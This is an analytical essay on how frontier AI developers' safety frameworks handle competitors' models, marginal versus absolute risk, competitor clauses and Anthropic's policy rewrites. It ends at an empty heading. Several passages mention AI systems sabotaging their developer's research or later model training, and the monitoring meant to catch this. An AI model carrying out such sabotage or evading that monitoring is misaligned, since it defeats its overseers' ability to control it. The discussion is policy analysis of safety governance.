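# What AI developers treat as given and what they treat as changeable in their safety planning

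## Safety frameworks, and what it means to take something as given

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish plans for keeping those models from causing severe harm. These plans rest partly on assumptions about what competitors will do, what the law will require, and how fast computing power and AI capabilities will grow, none of which any one company controls. A developer may accept such a factor as a fact and adapt to it, make its promises depend on how the factor turns out, or try to change it. The choice affects how hard developers compete and how much their safety promises are worth, since a company that regards a race as inevitable has less reason to hold back than one that thinks it can slow the race down.

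Developers set out these plans in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. A strategy document is an essay, post or policy paper in which a company or its leader explains the wider plan.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks centre on a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The developer's staff test new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must put the safeguards in place before going further, and someone in the company has to decide whether they are good enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes these requirements as "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

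OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the parts of a safety framework most clearly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

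Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by human experts. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI still treats any one result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release.

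A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. These might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to trusted customers, along with security controls against theft. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at that level, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model.

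At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse that decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

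Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected to the arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the advisory group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against executives' wishes. These arrangements matter for outside factors as well as test results, because the people who rule on a model's safety usually also judge what competitors are doing, and they work for a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

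### Where frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own on December 18. Google DeepMind followed with a broadly similar document. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ordinary risk management seemed insufficient because a framework also has to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged.

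At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. No Chinese company is on that list, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) meet this requirement with separate compliance documents.

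The twelve policies differ enough that readers can infer little about what a company has promised just from its having a framework. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds in METR's sense, and only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, as opposed to its release.

### Frameworks and strategy documents

A framework consists mostly of procedures and promises, while a strategy document consists mostly of beliefs about the world, which can be much broader than any procedure needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a long example published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first,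 but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation to make that happen.

The two kinds overlap. In his essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise has the if-then form of a framework, but its trigger is a belief held by the company's leaders, with no threshold or test, and an outsider could not tell whether it had occurred. Anthropic's framework opens with the company's prediction that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued, and the promises that follow make little sense without that belief. Reading only one of these documents would give a poor idea of what the company has committed to do.

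### Given, conditional, changeable

A developer treats an outside factor as *given* when it states the factor as a fact and adapts to it, as *conditional* when it makes a promise depend on how the factor turns out, and as *changeable* when it names steps to alter the factor. Merely hoping that competitors will behave better does not count as treating their behaviour as changeable. A document may also leave the factor out. The invented sentences below show how each treatment might read when the factor is a competitor.

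| Treatment | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Given | "Our competitor will release a model this capable by spring, so we are preparing for a world that has it." |
| Conditional | "We will hold our model back unless our competitor releases one as capable." |
| Changeable | "We will share our safety tests with our competitor and press it to use them." |
| Not mentioned | "We will hold our model back until its safeguards pass our tests." |

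Nearly every promise in a framework is conditional on what the developer's own model can do, so "conditional" here describes only promises that depend on something outside the company. The "until" in the table's last sentence refers to the developer's own work, so the sentence appears to be a unilateral commitment, a promise that holds whatever competitors do.

A single document can treat the same factor as given in one place and changeable in another. Google takes other companies' public models as given when it judges how much risk its own release would add, yet it also recommends security levels for the whole field to adopt. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay its models depend on how far along its competitors are and how careful they have been, but the same policy lists ways to influence those competitors, including setting an example and lobbying for regulation. These positions can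 be consistent, because a developer can't undo a competitor's past release but may still be able to influence the safeguards on its next model.

Forecasts are also easy to mistake for limits on action. A developer who predicts "our competitors will not slow down" needs a further argument to conclude "we cannot slow down," because that conclusion also depends on what the developer would lose or achieve by slowing down alone. Amodei's phrase about stopping similarly joins two separate claims, that a halt is infeasible and that it is undesirable. New evidence about what governments and companies would accept could overturn the first claim but would not affect the second.

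Anthropic's statement that it "cannot commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations alone also covers more than one kind of inability. The inability is close to literal for the highest grade of protection against model theft, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. In explaining the policy, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which calls that grade "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic could pause a model alone tomorrow. It doesn't promise to because it expects careless developers to take over the lead, a situation it concedes "has not yet arisen". That may be a good reason, but it is a forecast, and later events can count against it.

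A developer can expect AI progress to speed up without taking it as given, because it can still promise to stop when that happens. OpenAI's framework sets one of its Critical thresholds at the point where AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Even if an OpenAI researcher were confident that this would happen, the framework would still call for a halt at that point until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

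### The collective-action problem

Companies acting together can change some things that no single company can. This is usually because of a collective-action problem, where all would gain if everyone showed restraint but each has reason not to do so alone.

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help a novice build a weapon. Each would prefer that both spend three months on safeguards rather than that neither does. But a developer that waits alone loses customers and researchers to the other, and the public gains little, because anyone who wants the dangerous help can get it from the unguarded model. If the other developer does wait, releasing first is even more tempting. So each has reason to release now whatever it expects the other to do, and both release without the safeguards, though they would have preferred that both wait. To each company, the other's haste looks like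 something it can't change, but a law that bound both, or an agreement that each could check, would remove the reason for it.

Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. Google makes the narrower claim that certain safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

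The argument is strongest where one unguarded model is enough to cause the harm, as with weapons advice. It is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If an AI system might sabotage its developer's research, monitoring that system closely reduces the danger whether or not other developers monitor theirs.

Restraint may also put a developer at less of a disadvantage than the argument implies. Amodei believes that responsible conduct attracts staff and customers, and that other companies then copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". But to the extent he is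 right, a developer can gain by going first, and competitors' behaviour is less fixed than it would be in a pure collective-action problem.

### When a promise binds

The invented sentences commit developers to different things when a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are still three months from ready. The developer that left its competitor out has to wait. The one that made its promise conditional has to wait only until the competitor releases something as capable, and its own staff will probably judge whether that has happened. The developer that promised to press its competitor only has to try, so it could send over its safety tests and release the model the same day. The developer that took the competitor's model as given already used that forecast to choose its level of safeguards when it wrote the plan, and nothing in its sentence requires it to raise that level if the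 competitor's model never appears.

Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, so a framework that doesn't mention competitors isn't always the firmest promise. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did. A company that states the conditions under which it would depart from its plan at least gives outsiders notice and a chance to argue with the terms beforehand.

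That advantage depends on conditions that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. Conditions about competitors are especially hard to check, because developers know little about one another's unreleased models. One of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The company says it will often lack the information to know whether such a condition holds and will have to use its judgment.

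## Rivals' models as a baseline for acceptable risk

A developer that takes its competitors' models as given can judge its own model against what people can already get. If a rival's model explains how to make a toxin, a second model that explains it equally well may add little danger. Several developers reason this way in their current frameworks, which can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have judged too risky.

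### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is the total risk it poses, whatever other models exist. Its marginal risk is the difference that releasing it makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an AI model to build a weapon if they could, and 950 of them already have a rival's model that is equally capable and equally unguarded. A new release gives all 1,000 access to such a model, but only 50 of them lacked it before. If each person with access has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters from the new model's users is 0.1, of which the release adds 0.005.

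That small figure depends heavily on the two models being equal. If the new one raises each person's chance by a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000, that increase also applies to the other 950 people. The release then adds 0.015 to the expected number of disasters, taking it from 0.095 to 0.11, which is three times the earlier addition. To rule this out, a developer's staff would have to detect a ten per cent difference in how much two models help a weapon builder, and current tests are hardly that precise.

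The number of potential attackers a release adds can also change over time. If the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, the 950 people can no longer get help from the rival's model but can still get it from the new one. The release then accounts for all 1,000 potential attackers, up from 50 on its first day.

Like the collective-action argument, this reasoning is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can use one model in place of another. It is weaker for the risk that a model sabotages its own developer's research, because each company's model that might do this adds to the total risk.

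### Where rivals enter the assessment

Most large developers don't count rivals' newer models when they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Google uses a baseline without generative AI for its misuse thresholds, and Anthropic compares a model's help with novel biological weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so a rival's new release cannot keep a model below the threshold.

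Developers consider their rivals at the next step, when staff decide which safeguards are good enough. A competitor clause is a passage that lets a developer's safeguards vary with what other developers do.

**OpenAI.** The clause in the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* deals with a rival that has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a rival could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The company may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

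1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause is somewhat narrower than that summary because it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not abandon them.

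OpenAI's announcement and its framework differ on what can trigger the clause. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger is a rival's release of a high-risk system. The framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. This extends the clause considerably for misuse, because attackers can't use a model that a rival keeps to itself unless somebody steals it. In the example above, none of the 950 would have access yet.

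OpenAI's framework also allows rivals' models to affect its decisions in a second, less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. This part of the framework does not include the four conditions. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two passages relate, and the group could plausibly take a rival's model into account in an ordinary review without anyone announcing an adjustment.

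OpenAI's separate legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the *Preparedness Framework* does, and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Any adjustment under the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore have to be compatible with this document. But OpenAI doesn't give a number for "acceptable" risk there, and it draws on "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses risk, so rivals' models may still influence its judgment.

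**Google.** In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google includes comparison with rivals' models in its normal review of any model that reaches a misuse threshold. Before a public release, staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will deploy the model, how often people have tried such misuse, and what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons, for example, that its own release is less likely to add materially to the risk if another company's public model has reached the same threshold with weaker safeguards. The final test also concerns added risk, since Google accepts the safeguards if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release to an acceptable level.

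Google applies similar reasoning to model theft. For each capability threshold, it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. It may accept less if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, because a thief gains little from stealing what is available elsewhere. It describes its recommended levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. Google only has to match other developers, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the rival it cites. Two companies could both satisfy a matching rule like Google's with equally low security.

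When the danger is AI that speeds up AI research, Google drops other companies' models from the factors it uses to judge deployment safeguards, which fits the difference between misuse and sabotage. It still considers those models when judging security for the same danger. OpenAI's clause on rivals' models does not separate misuse from sabotage, and covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

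Anthropic's rules specify what the company must disclose and who must approve decisions more than they limit how much risk it may accept. In its regular Risk Reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

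If Anthropic finds that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out any benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

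Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies that those risks are given, though Anthropic's duty to report on advocacy implies that they are partly changeable. Anthropic sets no numerical limit on the absolute risk that the board and the trust may approve. It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever its competitors do, for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its promises to delay models, by contrast, apply only under certain competitive conditions and so depend on rivals.

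Meta published its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the framework, staff choose a "reference class" of comparable models, some of them from other companies, and use it to anticipate a new model's risks and the safeguards it will need. Incidents involving other models also inform the final assessment. The rules attached to Meta's risk thresholds do not let the company lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones.

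A rival's model could still affect which of Meta's thresholds applies. A model can reach the Critical level if its release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot prevent. If another company's model already enabled that scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely. Meta's model might then count as High, which would remove some limits on its further development, but Meta would still have to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deploying it.

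SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was formerly called xAI and still uses that name in its June 2026 framework. xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Its rules for accepting risk do not mention competitors' safeguards, although it lists market analysis among the information it gathers. Because "acceptable" leaves the company a great deal of discretion, rivals' models could still affect its judgment, even though the standard sounds absolute.

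In their February 2025 frameworks, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with what is already available when they decide whether it crosses a risk threshold. Microsoft considers how much the model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model crosses Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks only if it gives material help beyond public research and existing tools. If these baselines include rivals' AI models, one careless release could raise them enough that later models never cross the threshold. The safeguards attached to it would then never take effect, even if no one relaxed a requirement.

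| Developer | How rivals' models enter the decision | What limits their effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | May lower required safeguards; also counts as baseline risk | Four conditions for lowering safeguards; none stated for baseline risk |
| Google | A factor in accepting misuse risk and in setting security | Added risk must be acceptable; not a listed factor in deployment safeguards for AI research risks |
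| Anthropic | May help justify going ahead | Must state absolute risk; board and trust approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Meta | Reference class; may affect the Critical level | High-level models still need safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| SpaceXAI | No competitor clause in its rules for accepting risk | "Acceptable" has no fixed value |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Part of the baseline for a model's added capability | Review by company staff |
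| Amazon, 2025 | May count among existing tools | The added help must be material for the threshold to apply |

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its clause. It had an obvious occasion to do so in September 2026, when Astra became the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have looked for a less careful rival and argued for lower requirements, but it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model needed stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, new monitoring for OpenAI's most capable training runs adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need, so using a rival's conduct to justify lower requirements could have saved the company considerable money.

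This is only modest evidence that rivals' models have made no difference. The clause requires a public acknowledgment, but the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review of baseline risk does not. Google's comparison is also part of an ordinary review, and the passages that permit it do not require Google to announce when the comparison changes a decision. Anthropic would have to explain any reliance on marginal risk in a Risk Report, so outsiders would be more likely to learn about it.

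OpenAI may change or remove its clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The 2025 version still appears to be the published one.

### How small steps add up

Each release in a series can pass a marginal test while the total risk keeps rising. For example, a series might have five models, each able to do everything the previous one could and slightly more. The first poses a 1% risk of catastrophe, the second 2%, and so on. One company accepts any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. Another refuses to release any model whose absolute risk exceeds 2%.

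| Release | Risk already present | Risk added | Absolute risk of the model | One-point marginal test | Two-point absolute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 4 | 1 | 5 | Pass | Fail |

Under the marginal test, each release raises the baseline for the next, so total risk reaches five points even though nobody has broken the one-point rule. The absolute cap stops the series after the second model.

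The five releases need not all come from one company. OpenAI counts only other companies' models when it assesses baseline risk, and Google's example also concerns another company's model, so neither passage allows a company to justify its next release by citing its own last one. But two companies taking turns could each cite the other's latest model, and the total would rise just as it does in the table.

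An absolute cap, however, restrains only the developers that adopt it. If one company stops after the second model and a rival releases the third, the total still reaches three points. This is essentially why Anthropic dropped its own absolute standard in February 2026. A cap that applied to every developer would solve the problem, but it would need an authority able to measure the total and enforce the limit.

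Short of that, a company could track the total risk added by releases it had approved on marginal grounds, and promise to stop at a set limit. None of the clauses described here sets such a limit. Anthropic's duty to state absolute risk would at least make the increase visible.

### The dispute over OpenAI's clause

There is a serious case for letting a company's safeguards depend on what rivals' models allow. A filter strict enough to stop a weapon builder also turns away some biology students and security researchers. If the weapon builder can simply use a rival's model, the filter denies those students and researchers help while giving the public very little protection. A company that kept refusing them would mainly be ensuring that its own model wasn't the one misused.

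The objection is that a relative standard makes a careful developer's safeguards depend on a careless one's. Suppose OpenAI would normally require safeguards that stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop half. OpenAI could satisfy its fourth condition by stopping 51 per cent. Only the second condition, that the change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, could prevent this, and OpenAI has not put a number on "meaningfully". By the reasoning behind the clause, a reduction in OpenAI's safeguards would seem to matter less the weaker the rival's are.

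OpenAI presents the fourth condition as its protection against a "race to the bottom on safety". The condition would stop two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other's level. But it gives less protection against a third company that doesn't follow it. A single popular model with poor safeguards could lower what every careful developer required of itself, which is a realistic worry because several capable developers publish no framework at all.

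The fourth condition also depends on comparing safeguards, which is difficult. One filter may be better at stopping novices and another at stopping experts, and a company may know far more about its own monitoring than about a rival's. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell what level OpenAI requires, they will struggle to check whether a reduced level is still better than a competitor's. An independent laboratory's tests of both models would be more convincing than the company's own account.

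The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. This matters because of the timing problem in the first example, where 950 people lose one source of help but still have the other. A good version of the clause would set a review date and return to the original standard unless OpenAI could show again that the exception was justified.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

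The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the old moral argument behind these clauses in the essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that somebody else will take the job if he refuses.

Glover distinguishes this excuse from a similar one, that each person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits come upon 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later the bandits grow uneasy about this, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that we should count each bandit's share of the total harm,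 even when it is too small to perceive. The same argument applies to the ratchet, since each release adds a real point of risk, and a company can't dismiss the point it adds just because the total is much larger.

Sharing out the harm in this way does not settle the scientist's case, because his refusal may not change the total. Here Glover considers side effects. Taking the job may encourage others to do the same, and refusing it publicly may make others think again. The excuse also depends on a replacement doing the same work just as soon and just as well, which is often untrue. In these replies, consequences still decide the matter, but more of them are counted. For an AI developer, they would include the users who had no comparable model before, any improvement on the rival's model, and the pressure on other companies to follow.

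Sometimes an act makes no difference even when all its effects are counted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot would have been enough to kill. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

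The 950 people with access to two unguarded models are in a similar position. Only withdrawing both models would stop them. If each company uses the other's model as its baseline, each finds that its own model adds almost no marginal risk from these users, and the two assessments together leave out nearly all the danger. Parfit's argument gives both companies a reason to seek a joint withdrawal, but it is less clear what the argument requires of one company when the other refuses.

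Bernard Williams (1973) described a case in which refusal is harder to defend. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal, so refusing seems to make matters worse. Williams thought that a calculation of outcomes alone still ignored how closely a person's actions are tied to the commitments that make up his life.

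A company probably doesn't have integrity in that sense, although the people who work there do. But even if only consequences matter, a developer that reasons as George might has to prove more than one that says its release changes nothing. It has to show that whoever replaced it would be less careful, and that its presence in the field reduces the danger by more than its models add. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its rules require it to address the benefits of continuing and its efforts to change the industry, which is at least the right kind of evidence. OpenAI's and Google's clauses mainly concern how much risk the company would add and how its safeguards compare with those of the competitor it has chosen to cite.

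## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause lets a developer loosen its safeguards if a competitor is careless. Other promises do the opposite, committing a developer to slow down, or even stop competing, if its competitors are careful enough or far enough behind. OpenAI made the most drastic promise of this kind in 2018, and Anthropic has attached more limited ones to its current policy.

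### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

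The idea behind the promise is sound, because a leading laboratory that knows the runner-up will join it can spend months on safety tests without fear of being overtaken. But before the promise takes effect, OpenAI has to concede that the other project shares its values, takes enough care and will succeed first. The leaders of two close competitors are unlikely to agree on any of this. The trigger also depends on a forecast about someone else's unpublished research. If OpenAI expected both itself and a competitor to succeed within two years, it could decide that the competitor was not ahead and carry on competing. The promise is therefore most likely to take effect when OpenAI is clearly losing, which is when the leader has the most time for safety tests anyway.

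OpenAI appears never to have acted on the promise. Its board discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but the talks arose from the leadership crisis after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They ended without a deal, and the board did not present them as applying the Charter. Merging OpenAI into a competitor has since become much harder, because in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders, who would have reason to resist giving the company's work away. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains OpenAI's working safety rules, has no equivalent of the 2018 promise.

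### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's early policies appeared to bind the company whatever its competitors did. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could do catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

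*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, traces how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's safety policy grew. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. This wider exception closely resembles the competitor clause that OpenAI adopted in 2025. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's earlier commitments were conditional in principle.

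Even so, the old policy made Anthropic do things it might otherwise have put off. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers, which are separate filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic considers this a success and says that some other companies then built similar filters. The rules were also precise enough for the company to tell when it had broken them. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported completing one round of tests three days late.

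Anthropic changed its rules even though they were precise. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that weapon builders were more likely to get help by tricking a public model than by obtaining a stolen one. That may well be right, but a company has more freedom than a reader of the original promise would expect if it can redefine a standard around the time it has to meet it.

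### The February 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, the company stopped promising to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

Anthropic's main justification was the collective-action problem, but the company also described what had gone wrong with the old approach. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models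 were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same. Governments moved slowly and gave more attention to competitiveness. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

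According to Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's reasoning, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when declaring this meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Two decisions from 2026 fit this explanation. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned AI. In November, under the new policy, Anthropic declared that it had met a higher threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models.

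This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in those nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the November declaration also appeared in an amended prospectus for selling shares, and a company has legal reasons to be open with investors. Still, it is what we would expect if companies make declarations more readily when doing so has less serious consequences for them.

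The rewrite also loosened the rule that applies when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if others fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and rises above it if others do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to provide regardless of what its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. The recommendations in the second list mostly call for a developer to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, without prescribing how.

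| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; give policymakers proposals for detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security good enough to stop many state hackers |
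| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Security research, full records of AI development, tests of the models' alignment, better internal attacks on safeguards, outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves |

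The gap between the lists varies by type of risk. Anthropic expects but does not guarantee that it will meet its own recommendation for known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which would be a modest achievement if other developers did little.

Even the level of security that Anthropic recommends depends partly on competitors. Anthropic says developers should protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to guard against theft by one another. An agreement between developers could therefore make adequate security cheaper as well as reduce the pressure to hurry.

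### The status of Roadmap goals

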